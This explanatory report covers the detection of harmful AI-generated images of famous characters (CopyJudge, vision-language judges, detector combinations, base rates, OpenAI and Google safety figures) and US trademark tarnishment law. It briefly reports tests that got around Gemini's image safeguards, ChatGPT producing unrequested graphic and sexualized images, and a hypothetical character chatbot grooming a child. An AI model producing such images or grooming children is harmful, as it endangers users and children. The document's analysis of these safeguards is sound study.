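Companies already use libraries of known child sexual abuse images to check new files. A program reduces each known image to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and looks for matches. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes pairing this method with a classifier for material that isn't in the library yet. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes a similar pairing for user uploads.

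Comparing an image with hashes of *Frozen* posters would miss Elsa in a new scene, so other methods measure similarity more loosely, using embeddings or networks trained to recognize altered copies.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, tested several of these on ten characters, including Elsa, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, and on ten famous artworks. For each subject, they chose one picture they considered infringing and one they didn't from each of three image models. That made 30 pictures of each kind for the characters and the same for the artworks. The counts in the table follow from the accuracy and F1 scores they published. (F1 combines the share of infringing pictures caught with the share of flags that were correct.)

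| Method | Characters caught | Characters wrongly flagged | Artworks caught | Artworks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| SSCD, a copy-detection network | 30 | 25 | 28 | 4 |
| PDF-Emb, trained on human similarity ratings | 29 | 22 | 23 | 4 |
| CopyJudge | 25 | 0 | 26 | 0 |

SSCD did well on artworks, probably because *The Starry Night* is a single image with a fixed layout, but it flagged nearly everything on characters. CopyJudge, which uses vision-language models, was the only method tested that could tell an infringing character from a harmless one. The test was small, though, and the researchers chose each method's threshold to maximize its F1 score, which probably makes all the results look better than they would in use.

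### Asking a vision-language model

Hoag and colleagues tested 14 vision-language models on 14,809 images, some from the web and some AI-generated. For each image, the models had to identify whether it showed a famous subject and, if so, which one. The most accurate model was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 53.5% for always answering "no". The researchers used this model as the judge in their tests of image generators.

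The models may be better than that suggests. The human labels recorded whether each image contained one particular subject, while the models were asked whether it contained any famous character, celebrity or logo. If a web search for Zatanna, a DC Comics magician, returned a picture of Batman, a model that correctly detected Batman would apparently have been marked wrong. When the best model correctly detected a subject, it gave the right name 89.6% of the time. That model also did as well as a much larger one from the same family, so a service may not need the biggest model.

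A model that recognizes protected material may not act on that recognition. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) used 50,000 pairs of requests and content to test whether vision-language models respect copyright. Even leading commercial models had serious failings, including when the content carried a copyright notice.

### How CopyJudge reaches a decision

CopyJudge compares a generated picture with a reference picture, following a test that US courts use to decide whether two works are too similar. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o breaks both pictures into elements such as composition, theme and color. Another copy removes the elements that copyright probably doesn't protect, such as common patterns and general ideas. For example, the Hulk's torn pants are more distinctive than the general idea of a green, muscular man.

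Three more copies then score the similarity of what remains from 0 to 1, giving their confidence and reasons. They see examples of pairs that people have already rated. They also read one another's answers and can change their scores, for up to five rounds, until every pair of scores satisfies

|sᵢ − sⱼ| ≤ α

where sᵢ and sⱼ are two of the scores and α is the largest gap allowed. A final copy combines the scores and reasons, and the system flags the picture if the result is above a threshold.

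Liu and colleagues compared CopyJudge's decisions with people's ratings of 4,000 pairs from the D-Rep dataset, counting a rating of 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5 as infringing. Its decisions matched this standard 75.7% of the time. That is only slightly better than a program that never flagged anything, which would have been right about 73% of the time, because the published scores imply that about 27% of the pairs counted as infringing. The scores also imply that CopyJudge caught slightly under half of the infringing pairs. PDF-Emb, which was trained on 36,000 pairs from the same dataset, matched people's ratings 79.9% of the time, but it did far worse on characters.

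In a smaller test on 200 pairs, the debate and the other steps modestly raised agreement with people, from 73.7% for a single GPT-4o to 78.5% for the full system. The full system took 88.7 seconds per picture, while a single call took about 12. Checking each of OpenAI's 4 billion images a week against one reference picture with the full system would mean running nearly 590,000 comparisons at any moment.

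A service can also use CopyJudge's reasons to rewrite the prompt and try again. For characters generated by Stable Diffusion 2, this lowered the average infringement score from 0.81 to 0.45. But CopyJudge both guided the rewriting and scored the results, so the improvement needs an independent check.

Copyright similarity is also the wrong way to measure whether a character appears in a harmful context. The researchers found that CopyJudge is sometimes too sensitive to composition. An image of Elsa standing over a dying man looks unlike any *Frozen* poster, so a judge like CopyJudge could give it a lower similarity score than a harmless image of her in a familiar pose.

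### When two detectors have to agree

A service with a license for Elsa wants to block her only in harmful scenes. Suppose one detector flags 90% of pictures of Elsa, and another flags 90% of violent pictures. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pictures of Elsa stabbing someone.

The service could instead block a picture if either detector flags it. That would catch 99% of the stabbings but also block most of the birthday cards. The table shows the share of pictures each rule would block, assuming each detector wrongly flags 5% of pictures without its target.

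| Picture | Both must flag it | Either can flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa stabbing someone | 81% | 99% |
| Elsa at a birthday party | 4.5% | 90.5% |
| A stranger stabbing someone | 4.5% | 90.5% |
| A stranger at a birthday party | 0.25% | 9.75% |

The detectors' mistakes may not be independent, since both might fail on a dark picture, for example. The rule that requires both would catch 90% if they always missed the same pictures and 80% if they never did, so 81% is close to the worst case for detectors this accurate.

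One compromise is to vary the threshold by character, as in the special care design. The service might block an image of a stranger only if its violence score is above 0.8, but block an image of Elsa if the score is above 0.4. OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card describes a similar approach for real people, with stricter moderation thresholds for content involving minors.

This still doesn't help when neither half looks harmful, as with Copilot's picture of Elsa in an army uniform. In November 2025, The Verge reported that Google's Gemini app had made a picture of Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers (Ricker, 2025, *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*). A detector that looks for blood could easily pass that picture, because recognizing the harm requires knowing about the September 11 attacks.

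Child safety teams face a similar choice. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some systems combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, while others train one classifier on actual abuse material. The combined systems can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. One classifier trained on characters in violent scenes might likewise outperform separate detectors for characters and violence. Developers could generate many of the pictures needed to train it.

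They could also ask a vision-language model directly whether a picture shows a children's character in a harmful setting. This seems the most promising approach, but neither Hoag and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested it.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

The false alarms that affect prompt detectors become a bigger problem when the target is rarer. Suppose a service makes 10 million images a day and 1 in 10,000 shows a character in a harmful context. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

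There are 1,000 harmful images, so the detector catches 950 and misses 50. It also wrongly blocks 1% of the other 9,999,000, which is 99,990. Of its 100,940 blocks, only 0.94% are correct. In general, the share of correct blocks is

pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of images that are harmful, r is the share of harmful images caught and f is the share of harmless images wrongly flagged. Catching every harmful image would barely improve the result, because nearly all the blocks come from the false alarms. At the volume that OpenAI reports, the same rates would mean about 5.7 million wrong blocks a day.

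A second review can help a lot because it only checks the flagged images. Suppose it also catches 95% of the harmful images it checks and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The service would then block about 903 harmful images and 1,000 harmless ones, so about 47% of the blocked images would be harmful. But it would miss about 97 harmful images instead of 50.

That calculation assumes the second review makes different mistakes from the first. If one model misclassifies a red scarf as blood, the other may well do the same. If the second review kept blocking 20% of the harmless images, only about 4% of the final blocks would be correct.

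The second review can be slower and more careful than the first. Running CopyJudge on the 100,940 flagged images would mean making about 104 comparisons at once, which is far more manageable than checking every image. People could also do the review, but at ten seconds an image they would need 280 hours a day, and users would have to wait for their pictures. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends a Google service that ranks suspected child abuse images so that people review the most likely cases first.

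### What companies say about their own checks

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives unusually detailed results. A "safety reasoning model" checks pictures against OpenAI's policies before users see them. OpenAI tested the checks with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images, running them more than once in thinking mode, where the model reasons before it draws. An automated grader decided which images broke the rules.

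| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |

In thinking mode, the model turned many bad requests into harmless pictures, so only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. Those that did were apparently harder to catch, but the lower catch rates don't mean that thinking mode showed more forbidden images.

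In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the forbidden images, the prompt check missed 22.8%, and 3.9% got past both. If the misses were independent, 2.9% would have gotten past both. So the two checks tend to miss some of the same images, but using both still lets through far fewer than using either alone.

OpenAI's September card for Images 2.5 reports that, with all safeguards in place, 1.09% of hostile prompts ended in a forbidden image for one version of the model, Sunburst, and 1.41% for another, Flare. Images 2.0 had a rate of 1.64% on the same prompts, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. In the April test, the rate for Images 2.0 in standard mode was 0.87%, so these figures depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

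For Sunburst, the rate was zero for extremism, 0.36% for hate and 2.86% for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, which might include an image of Pikachu robbing a pharmacy.

Neither card reports how often the safeguards block harmless pictures. Without that figure, nobody outside OpenAI can do the base-rate calculation for its real service. The tests also depend on OpenAI's own grader, so they don't count any harm the grader fails to recognize.

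Google publishes less about its filters. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* explain that its video service, Veo, withholds videos that fail a safety check. Veo has separate error codes for violence, sexual content, hate and "third-party content", but the guidelines don't describe a rule for combinations of these. Among Google DeepMind's 2026 model cards, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* mentions "safety filtering" and *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a video model, mentions "advanced production filters". None of the three documents gives error rates.

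Smaller developers can use OpenAI's free moderation model, but it has large gaps for this purpose. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it checks images for violence, self-harm and sexual content. It checks for hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors only in text, and it has no category for characters. It might therefore pass a picture of SpongeBob dressed as Hitler unless the picture was also violent. The document's accuracy figures cover only text.

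### What outsiders have found

Independent tests suggest that forbidden images still get through, but most of these tests are too small to give a reliable rate. In *Safety Evaluation of Google’s Gemini Nano Banana Image Model* (2025), 24 attempts produced 21 images, and human reviewers considered 19 of them unsafe. They rated 12 of the images suggestive rather than explicit. The test covered only eight cases and used methods meant to get around the safeguards, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

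CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes tests of ChatGPT's image generator that the BBC reported in 2026. Small changes to harmless prompts led to unrequested graphic violence and sexualized images. OpenAI had added safeguards after the researchers raised the problem in January. An output check should be particularly useful here because the prompts give little warning, but in these cases it evidently failed.

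Others complain that the filters block too much. On Google's developer forum, a user of *Nano Banana Pro* wrote that its image filter had begun to block entire categories of clothing, and that this forced businesses to go back to expensive photo shoots. One complaint can't establish an error rate, but it illustrates how false alarms can cost businesses money.

### Obscure and stylized characters

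Hoag and colleagues tested 14 image generators and found that popular subjects appeared recognizably 1.7 times as often as less popular ones, but the generators refused requests for popular subjects only 1.2 times as often. Obscure characters are therefore safer mainly because models draw them less well. That protection disappears if a user uploads a picture of the character or adds a LoRA trained on the character.

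A vision-language model may also fail to recognize a character from a small webcomic. A reference library is more useful here, because the artist can supply pictures of the character. A system like CopyJudge can then compare the generated image with those pictures, even if the character wasn't in its training data.

A classifier may also miss characters in pictures that show several. Hoag and colleagues instructed the model to name only one subject, preferring the largest. If a service had a license for SpongeBob but not for a small webcomic character standing behind him, a filter with those instructions could miss the webcomic character.

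The service has to decide how closely a stylized figure must resemble a character to count. Under the same instructions, the model was supposed to count partial, stylized and altered depictions, but answer "no" if a figure was too generic to name. It should therefore count a charcoal sketch of Elsa but not a blonde woman in a blue dress, although a child might take her for Elsa in a picture full of ice and snow.

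### Video and conversation

Checking a video requires choosing which frames to examine. Checking one frame per second will miss a half-second stabbing about half the time. Checking more frames catches more harmful content but also creates more false alarms. If each frame of a harmless video has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, checking ten frames wrongly blocks 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of harmless videos. Real frames resemble one another, so the actual increase would be smaller.

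The harm may also depend on more than a single frame. SpongeBob might appear in a military coat while an offscreen voice gives a hateful speech, and neither the picture nor the words alone would show the whole problem. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes checks across multiple frames and audio transcripts. The system also has to consider the frames and transcript together, or it will miss harm that comes from the combination, as two separate detectors would.

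With chatbots, this problem can develop over many messages. A bot playing Elsa might ask a child to keep a secret. That could be harmless before a surprise party but is worrying after weeks of flattery and questions about whether the child is alone. A filter that reads one message at a time would probably miss the difference. The service needs to check the whole conversation, perhaps by keeping a running summary and rereading the full text when the risk seems to rise.

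Even strong text classifiers make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models that apply a developer's written policy to text. Their F1 scores were about 83% on one moderation benchmark and 79 to 80% on another. OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can do better, and that the gpt-oss-safeguard models can be slow and expensive to run. Neither benchmark measures whether a classifier can recognize a character slowly grooming a child.

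For some cases, companies add human review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI child safety policies block AI-generated CSAM through detection and industry collaboration*, OpenAI uses both context-aware classifiers and expert reviewers to find users who upload abuse images during sexual role-play. A similar system could help with character chatbots, but strangers would sometimes read private conversations.

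### Parody

A classifier can't reliably distinguish parody from abuse, because the same picture can be either, depending on who made it, why, and where it appears.

The prompt can suggest the purpose of an image. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 describes a safety model trained to reason about "prompt intent" as well as policy. But users can falsely label a request as satire, and real satirists may not state their purpose. The card also lists religious satire among the things its safeguards should protect against, so for OpenAI a satirical purpose doesn't always make an image acceptable.

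A service could set looser limits for adults, show borderline pictures only to the person who requested them, or let users appeal. These measures would leave more room for parody while keeping some harmful pictures away from children. But once someone downloads a picture and posts it elsewhere, the service can no longer control who sees it.

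## When does a harmful depiction legally tarnish a famous character?

An owner who finds a harmful picture of its character online can turn to trademark law. A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that identifies who makes a product. Most trademark disputes are about confusion, such as when a shopper buys a knockoff doll thinking Disney made it. Many harmful pictures cause little confusion of this kind, because few people who see a picture of Elsa stabbing a man will think Disney drew it.

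A claim of tarnishment doesn't depend on confusion. Under section 1125(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, the owner of a famous mark can get an injunction, a court order to stop, against someone whose similar mark is likely to harm the famous one's reputation. The owner doesn't have to show that it competes with that person or has lost any money. It does have to prove the following:

- Its mark was already famous when the other person started using theirs.
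- The other person is using a similar mark or trade name in commerce.
- The similarity leads people to associate the two marks, and the association is likely to harm the famous mark's reputation.

(Whether an AI company "uses" a mark when a customer writes the prompt is a separate question, so the examples here concern the person who publishes or sells the picture.)

An owner who wins a tarnishment claim usually gets an injunction but no money. A court can award money for tarnishment only if the defendant willfully intended to harm the famous mark's reputation, and somebody who sells obscene Elsa stickers for a quick profit may not have intended that. In blurring, the other kind of dilution, a similar mark makes the famous one less distinctive. A court can award money for blurring if the defendant willfully intended to trade on the famous mark's recognition, so an owner has a reason to bring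 both claims.

### When is a character a trademark?

For a mark to be famous under the statute, the general US public must widely recognize it as a "designation of source", a sign of who is behind a product. Nearly every American child recognizes Elsa as a character, but that alone doesn't make her a famous mark. Her name and picture work as a trademark on a backpack, where a parent may take them to mean that Disney made or approved it. In the film she is part of a story, and copyright is her main protection.

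To decide whether a mark is famous, courts can consider how long and how widely the owner or others have advertised it, how much the owner has sold under it, how many people recognize it and whether it is federally registered. Merchandise is therefore the most useful evidence for a character. Mickey Mouse has been on watches since the 1930s and would probably qualify easily. A villain who appears in one popular film but on few products might not, even if most people could name him.

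The depiction has to resemble the character fairly closely. According to a leading treatise that courts often cite, a substantial share of the relevant customers must see the two marks as essentially the same. A blonde woman in a blue dress probably isn't close enough to Elsa, but a slightly altered SpongeBob could qualify if most viewers take him for the real one.

### Uses that don't count

News reporting and commentary are exempt, so a newspaper can print a picture of SpongeBob as Hitler in an article about AI videos. Any noncommercial use is also exempt, as is fair use, as long as the person isn't using the famous mark as a brand for their own goods. Fair use includes comparative advertising, as well as parody, criticism and comment aimed at the mark's owner or its products. The exemption also covers "facilitation" of fair use, which may matter to companies whose tools people use for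 parody.

Congress first explicitly protected parody from trademark dilution claims in 2006. The original exclusions, listed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report No. 104-374* (1995), covered comparative advertising, noncommercial use and news. Some trademark owners had tried to use the original law against parody and criticism of their marks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Famous, Distinctive Marks*.

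The parody example in the statute is narrow. A cartoon of Elsa charging children $90 to build a snowman fits it, because making fun of Disney's prices is a comment on the mark's owner. A cartoon that shows Elsa as a head of state closing the border does not fit, because it uses her to make fun of a politician. A court could still treat the second cartoon as fair use, since the statute introduces its examples with the word "including", but the cartoon's author would be safer relying on the exemption for noncommercial use.

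A parodist can also lose the fair-use exemption later by making the character part of their own brand, for example if the cartoonist launches a clothing line called Stabby Elsa and puts the drawing on the label.

### From actual harm to likely harm

The current standard grew out of a dispute over a shop's name. In 1998 an army colonel at Fort Knox, Kentucky, saw an ad for Victor's Secret, which sold lingerie, adult videos and novelties. He was offended and told Victoria's Secret. The owners, Victor and Cathy Moseley, renamed the shop Victor's Little Secret, but Victoria's Secret still sued them.

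The lower courts ordered the Moseleys to stop using the name. *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue, Inc.* (Stevens, 2003) reversed them, holding that an owner had to prove actual dilution, not just likely dilution. The colonel's testimony didn't help because he was offended by the shop, not by Victoria's Secret. According to a Kirkland & Ellis article, the Court also questioned whether the wording of the original law covered tarnishment at all.

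Congress rejected that decision in 2006. A House committee thought having to prove actual harm put an "undue burden" on trademark owners, according to Courthouse News. The new Act requires only a likelihood of dilution and expressly covers tarnishment. Johnson, in *ACLU Testimony*, had urged Congress to keep requiring proof of actual harm, so that owners couldn't use trademark law as a pretext for stifling criticism and parody. *The 2006 Trademark Dilution Revision Act Rolls Out a Luxury Claim* argues that the Act nonetheless narrowed dilution law on balance, because it made fame harder to prove and the exclusions clearer.

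Victoria's Secret then won under the new Act. In *V Secret Catalogue, Inc., et al. v. Moseley, et al.* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found "a kind of rebuttable presumption, or at least a very strong inference" of tarnishment when a new mark is used to sell sex-related products and people clearly connect it with a famous one. Under a rebuttable presumption, the defendant loses unless it produces contrary evidence. The judges cited eight earlier federal cases with the same outcome and found no exceptions, according to Klemchuk's *Guilt by Association*.

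Of the three judges, one called the rule a presumption, another called it only an inference, and the third dissented, according to the trademark blog Secondary Meaning (2010). In *A First Look by Tom McCarthy*, McCarthy (2010), who wrote the treatise mentioned above, agreed with the dissent and called the majority's approach "wildly misguided". He pointed out that the courts had now accepted the colonel's testimony as a sign of likely tarnishment, although the Supreme Court had found that the same testimony showed no harm. His objection is strong because a man's low opinion of Victor's Little Secret doesn't show what he thinks of Victoria's Secret, even though Congress had lowered the amount of harm an owner must prove.

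### Jack Daniel's and the dog toy

The most important recent case involves a whiskey brand rather than a cartoon character. In 2014, VIP Products began selling Bad Spaniels, a squeaky dog toy that looks like a bottle of Jack Daniel's. The toy has "Old No. 2" where the real label has "Old No. 7", and "43% POO BY VOL." in place of the alcohol content. After a trial, a district court banned the toy in 2018 for both confusion and tarnishment. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out the tarnishment finding, holding that the First Amendment protected the toy's humorous message.

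The Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside on June 8, 2023. VIP was using the name and bottle design as trademarks for its own toy. The exemption for noncommercial use doesn't protect parody, criticism or commentary when someone uses a mark that way, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC*. The ruling is narrow, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Court was not deciding "how far the 'noncommercial use' exclusion goes", KUOW's *Supreme Court sides with Jack Daniel's in trademark dispute* (2023) reported. It therefore settles little for a cartoonist who draws a drunken Mickey Mouse but sells nothing under Mickey's name.

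The Court also left open whether the toy tarnished the whiskey. In 2025 the district court found tarnishment but no likely confusion, and banned the toy again. On August 4, 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban and ordered judgment for VIP in *VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties* (Smith, 2026).

The judges first assessed whether each mark was famous. Jack Daniel's had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on promotion and sold more than 75 million cases of whiskey, and about 98% of consumers recognized the brand when prompted. This was enough to show that the name "Jack Daniel's" and the bottle's overall look, or trade dress, were famous. It wasn't enough for "Old No. 7", which the company had held as a trademark since 1904, because nobody had shown that this mark was famous by itself.

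Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Rules that Dilution Is Mark by Mark* concludes that the fame of a company's main brand doesn't necessarily extend to the rest of its portfolio. So proof that the whole country knows the name "Disney" wouldn't show that Elsa or Olaf is a famous mark.

Next, the judges counted only the parts of the toy that resembled a famous mark. They excluded "Old No. 2" because "Old No. 7" wasn't famous, and "43% POO BY VOL." because the alcohol content on a whiskey label isn't a trademark. That left the name "Bad Spaniels" and the toy's overall look, neither of which is offensive in itself.

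An inoffensive mark can still tarnish a famous one through its context. The judges wrote that using a famous mark "or a closely related depiction" on a pornographic, illegal or poor-quality product may tarnish the mark. One of their examples was "Newprot", a cigarette brand whose name resembled Newport's and whose product may have contained synthetic marijuana.

Most harmful pictures of characters would have to be judged by their context. In a picture of Elsa with a bloody knife and a dying man, only Elsa matches Disney's mark, and she may look just as she does on a lunchbox. The knife and the man are context. The phrase "closely related depiction" helps trademark owners because it suggests that a picture, like a name, can tarnish a mark.

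### Evidence of harm

Jack Daniel's relied on Itamar Simonson, an expert in consumer psychology, who used a 1970s model that treats a brand as a network of words, images and feelings in people's memory. In his view, the toy added defecation to that network, and people would transfer their disgust to the whiskey, largely without noticing. He agreed that no customer would think the whiskey contained any "poo".

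The Ninth Circuit judges found this too general. Simonson had not studied the toy, and his research showed at most that people feel disgust when they connect excrement with food or drink. The judges called it "pure conjecture" that a joke on a dog toy would cause the same disgust as the same words on something people consume. They also cited a 2008 case about another VIP toy, "Buttwiper", in which the maker of Budweiser failed to get an order because it had no evidence of harm to its reputation.

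Another criticism was that Simonson had ignored the joke. After the Supreme Court's ruling, VIP couldn't use parody as a complete defense, but a court can still consider it when deciding whether harm is likely. A good parody conveys both that it is the original and that it isn't. When the joke is obvious, people are less likely to think less of the whiskey because of it.

This reasoning could matter a great deal for AI-generated videos. A crude drawing of SpongeBob robbing a bank is plainly a joke, but this reasoning would protect a polished clip much less if it had the show's style, the right voice and no sign of a joke.

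The owner bears the burden of proof throughout. An owner doesn't always need a survey or an expert, because a court can sometimes tell from the marks themselves that harm is likely. Jack Daniel's couldn't rely on the marks alone because it had conceded that "Bad Spaniels" wasn't offensive on its face.

An experiment would be a sensible way to prove harm, though the opinion doesn't prescribe a method. Disney could show one group of parents the picture of Elsa with the knife and another group a harmless fan picture of her, then ask everyone how they feel about buying Elsa products. If 30% of the first group and 12% of the second had become less willing to buy, the 18-point difference would be evidence of harm to Elsa's own reputation. Disney would risk finding no difference, because many parents might be disgusted with whoever made the picture but think no worse of Elsa, just as the colonel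 thought no worse of Victoria's Secret.

### Is the claim now too hard to prove?

Trademark owners can fairly complain that the judges examined parts of the label separately. Jack Daniel's had argued that what matters is how the defendant uses a mark in the real world. A shopper sees the whole toy, including the words about poo below "Bad Spaniels." The same is true of pictures, where the offense usually comes from the combination of elements. But the judges also considered all the toilet humor together and still found no proof of harm.

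In January 2023 a coalition of business groups urged the Supreme Court to apply the ordinary standards to "purportedly humorous" uses of trademarks, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023). Trademark lawyer Jeff Wakolbinger thinks the 2026 ruling "makes dilution by tarnishment a very difficult claim to prove", but that blurring remains important for owners of truly famous marks (BCLP's *Jeff Wakolbinger Shares Insights on Ninth Circuit Case with World Trademark Review*). Owners could also argue that requiring evidence about each product brings back some of the burden that Congress tried to remove in 2006.

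Law professor Eric Goldman agrees that trademark owners will find it very hard to win against parody products. In *It's Hard for Parodic Products to Tarnish Famous Trademarks*, on his blog, he complains that the judges never defined a mark that is tarnishing on its face. He asks whether "Pooping Spaniels" would have counted, or "Enjoy Cocaine", a well-known play on Coca-Cola's slogan. He also thinks the judges said too little about the bottle's look. That gap is a problem for owners of characters, who will usually be complaining about a picture. If a model draws Elsa naked, for example, the opinion doesn't make clear whether her body is part of the mark or part of the context.

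Goldman has little sympathy for Jack Daniel's, however. He suspects that the company spent so much on the case to intimidate future parodists. He also thinks the flaws in its evidence would be easy to fix with a few more survey questions. (He treats Simonson's work as a survey, although the judges' complaint was that Simonson had not studied the toy.)

Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who represented a group of law professors in the case, writes in her blog post *not with a bang, but with a whimper of whipped dogs* that there was no evidence that noticing a negative message on a parody would damage the reputation of the product it mocks. She is right that this has to be shown, not assumed, because people can enjoy a filthy joke about a brand for years and keep buying it.

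The ruling's demand for evidence is easier to defend than its treatment of the label. A company that wants a product banned should be able to show that this particular product is likely to hurt it. It is less obvious why a court should set aside the toy's rudest words when deciding whether the toy is rude. As Brannen (2026) points out in *Dog Toy Maker Has Its Day with Ninth Circuit Trademark Decision*, the ruling is still much narrower than the Ninth Circuit's 2020 decision. The earlier decision gave the toy heightened protection as free expression, while the new one found only that Jack Daniel's hadn't proved its case.

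### A cheerleader's uniform and a Muppet

The Ninth Circuit judges supported their point about pornography by citing *Dallas Cowboys Cheerleaders v. Pussycat Cinema* (1979), in which a federal court in New York stopped the distribution of a pornographic film. A performer in the film wore a uniform that closely resembled the cheerleaders'. The case is a useful comparison for fictional characters because viewers connected the film to the cheerleaders through a costume. Viewers could recognize Elsa in the same way if a model drew a naked woman with her cape and braid.

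But the case came 17 years before there was a federal claim for dilution, and it involved confusion as well as harm to reputation. According to the official comment in the Ninth Circuit's *15.32 Trademark Dilution (15 U.S.C. § 1125(c))* (2025), a guide to instructing juries, courts generally shouldn't rely on dilution cases from before the 2006 Act. The Sixth Circuit's decision about Victor's Little Secret is better support because it applies the current law, although the 2026 opinion doesn't adopt the Sixth Circuit's presumption.

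The judges also cited *Hormel Foods v. Jim Henson Productions* (1996), in which the maker of the canned meat Spam sued over Spa'am, a comic wild boar in a Muppet film. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found no likelihood of tarnishment, partly because the parody was so clear. The lower court had called it a "not particularly offensive joke" and couldn't believe it would damage a brand that had already survived so much humor at its expense.

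That case shows that an unflattering association isn't enough by itself to prove tarnishment. It doesn't show how much protection a character gets as a famous mark, because the character was the one accused of doing the damage. Spa'am was also harmless family fun, and a court could easily find a video of SpongeBob praising Hitler harmful even if it were just as obviously a parody.

### Mickey Mouse in pornography

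Suppose a website sells AI-generated pornography under the name "Mickey Mouse After Dark", with Mickey's face as its logo. Disney would have about as strong a tarnishment claim as anyone can have. It should have little trouble proving that Mickey is famous as a mark, and the site's name and logo are nearly identical to Disney's marks. Because the website uses Mickey as a brand to sell something, neither the fair-use nor the noncommercial-use exemption should apply.

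Proving harm would depend partly on where Disney sued. In Kentucky or another state in the Sixth Circuit, the court would presume harm, and the website would have to produce evidence to the contrary. In California, Disney would have to prove that harm was likely. The Ninth Circuit's remarks about pornography would help, but a careful company would also bring a survey. The website might call its pictures a parody, but a court may not see much parody in pornography that uses Mickey mainly to attract customers.

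Disney would very likely get a court order against the name and the logo, but the order might not cover every picture on the site. A picture in which Mickey is only the subject may not use him as a trademark, and copyright would probably be easier for Disney to enforce against those pictures.

### Mickey Mouse in a political satire

Suppose a user generates a picture of Mickey in a general's uniform, ordering an air strike on a village, and posts it for free with a caption attacking the government's foreign policy. The picture is almost certainly exempt from a tarnishment claim as a noncommercial use, even if Disney and some parents hate it. A court wouldn't need to decide whether it was fair, funny or harmful.

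The answer is less certain if the user sells the picture as a poster, because the Supreme Court has not decided how far the exemption reaches. The Federalist Society's *Trademark Anti-Dilution Laws as Cultural Censorship* argues that commercial expression is often hard to separate from noncommercial expression. The user could still say that Mickey is the subject of the poster and not a sign of who made it. Most buyers should also see the political point, which makes harm to Mickey's reputation less likely. But if the user made General Mickey the logo of a T-shirt company, the parody would be just one factor for the court to weigh, as it was for Bad Spaniels.

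The exemption for noncommercial use doesn't require a political point. A person who posts pornographic pictures of Mickey for free, just to shock people, has much the same defense as the satirist. Tarnishment law can't do much about many of the worst pictures, because people often share them without selling anything.

### An obscure game character in a gory scene

Suppose a small studio's game has 200,000 devoted players, and a rival advertises its own game with an AI-generated picture of the hero being torn apart. The studio would lose a tarnishment claim, even though the advertisement is commercial and the picture is vile, because the hero doesn't meet the first requirement, fame. The Ninth Circuit requires a famous mark to be a "household name", and fame within a niche doesn't count. A large publisher with an obscure character would have the same problem, because the publisher's fame doesn't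 make the character famous.

If the hero were Mario, Nintendo would have a real case, but probably a weaker one than Disney has against the pornography site. The 2026 opinion gives pornography, illegal products and poor quality as examples of tarnishing contexts, and the Sixth Circuit's presumption covers only sex-related products, so neither covers gore. The Ninth Circuit judges quoted an older formula, an "unwholesome or unsavory context", which is broad enough to include gore or a Nazi rally. Nintendo would still have to persuade the court that people were likely to think worse of Mario, which could be harder to show for adult players used to violent games than for parents.

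### Does tarnishment law violate free speech?

VIP also argued that the law against tarnishment is unconstitutional, based on two Supreme Court decisions about registering trademarks. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), a case brought by the leader of the rock band The Slants, the Court struck down a ban on registering disparaging marks. In *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), it struck down a ban on registering "immoral or scandalous" marks, which the government had used to refuse to register the clothing brand FUCT's name. The Court objected in both cases that the government was favoring some viewpoints over others.

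Tarnishment law seems to have a similar problem, because it treats a message differently depending on whether it flatters or damages the famous mark. A court can order a company to stop using a mark like Elsa's in a way that makes people think less of her. A use that makes people admire her may face other trademark claims, but it isn't tarnishment. An injunction is also harsher than a refusal to register a mark, since The Slants could keep performing under their name without a registration.

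Defenders of tarnishment law can reasonably reply that it applies to commercial uses of marks, and that the Constitution generally gives commercial speech less protection than political speech. The law's exemptions for news, noncommercial use and fair use also protect much of the speech that critics worry about most. Defenders could also say that the law punishes harm to a business's reputation, whatever opinion the speaker holds. In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on registering a living person's name as a trademark without consent, which showed that a content-based trademark rule can be valid. But the Court considered that rule neutral between viewpoints and relied partly on its long history. Federal dilution law dates only from the 1990s, and critics of tarnishment deny that it is neutral.

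The constitutional argument remains undecided in VIP's case. The district court held that the company had given it up by not raising it at the start of the lawsuit. The federal government joined the case to defend the law. The Ninth Circuit then ruled for VIP on the evidence and expressly declined to decide the constitutional question.

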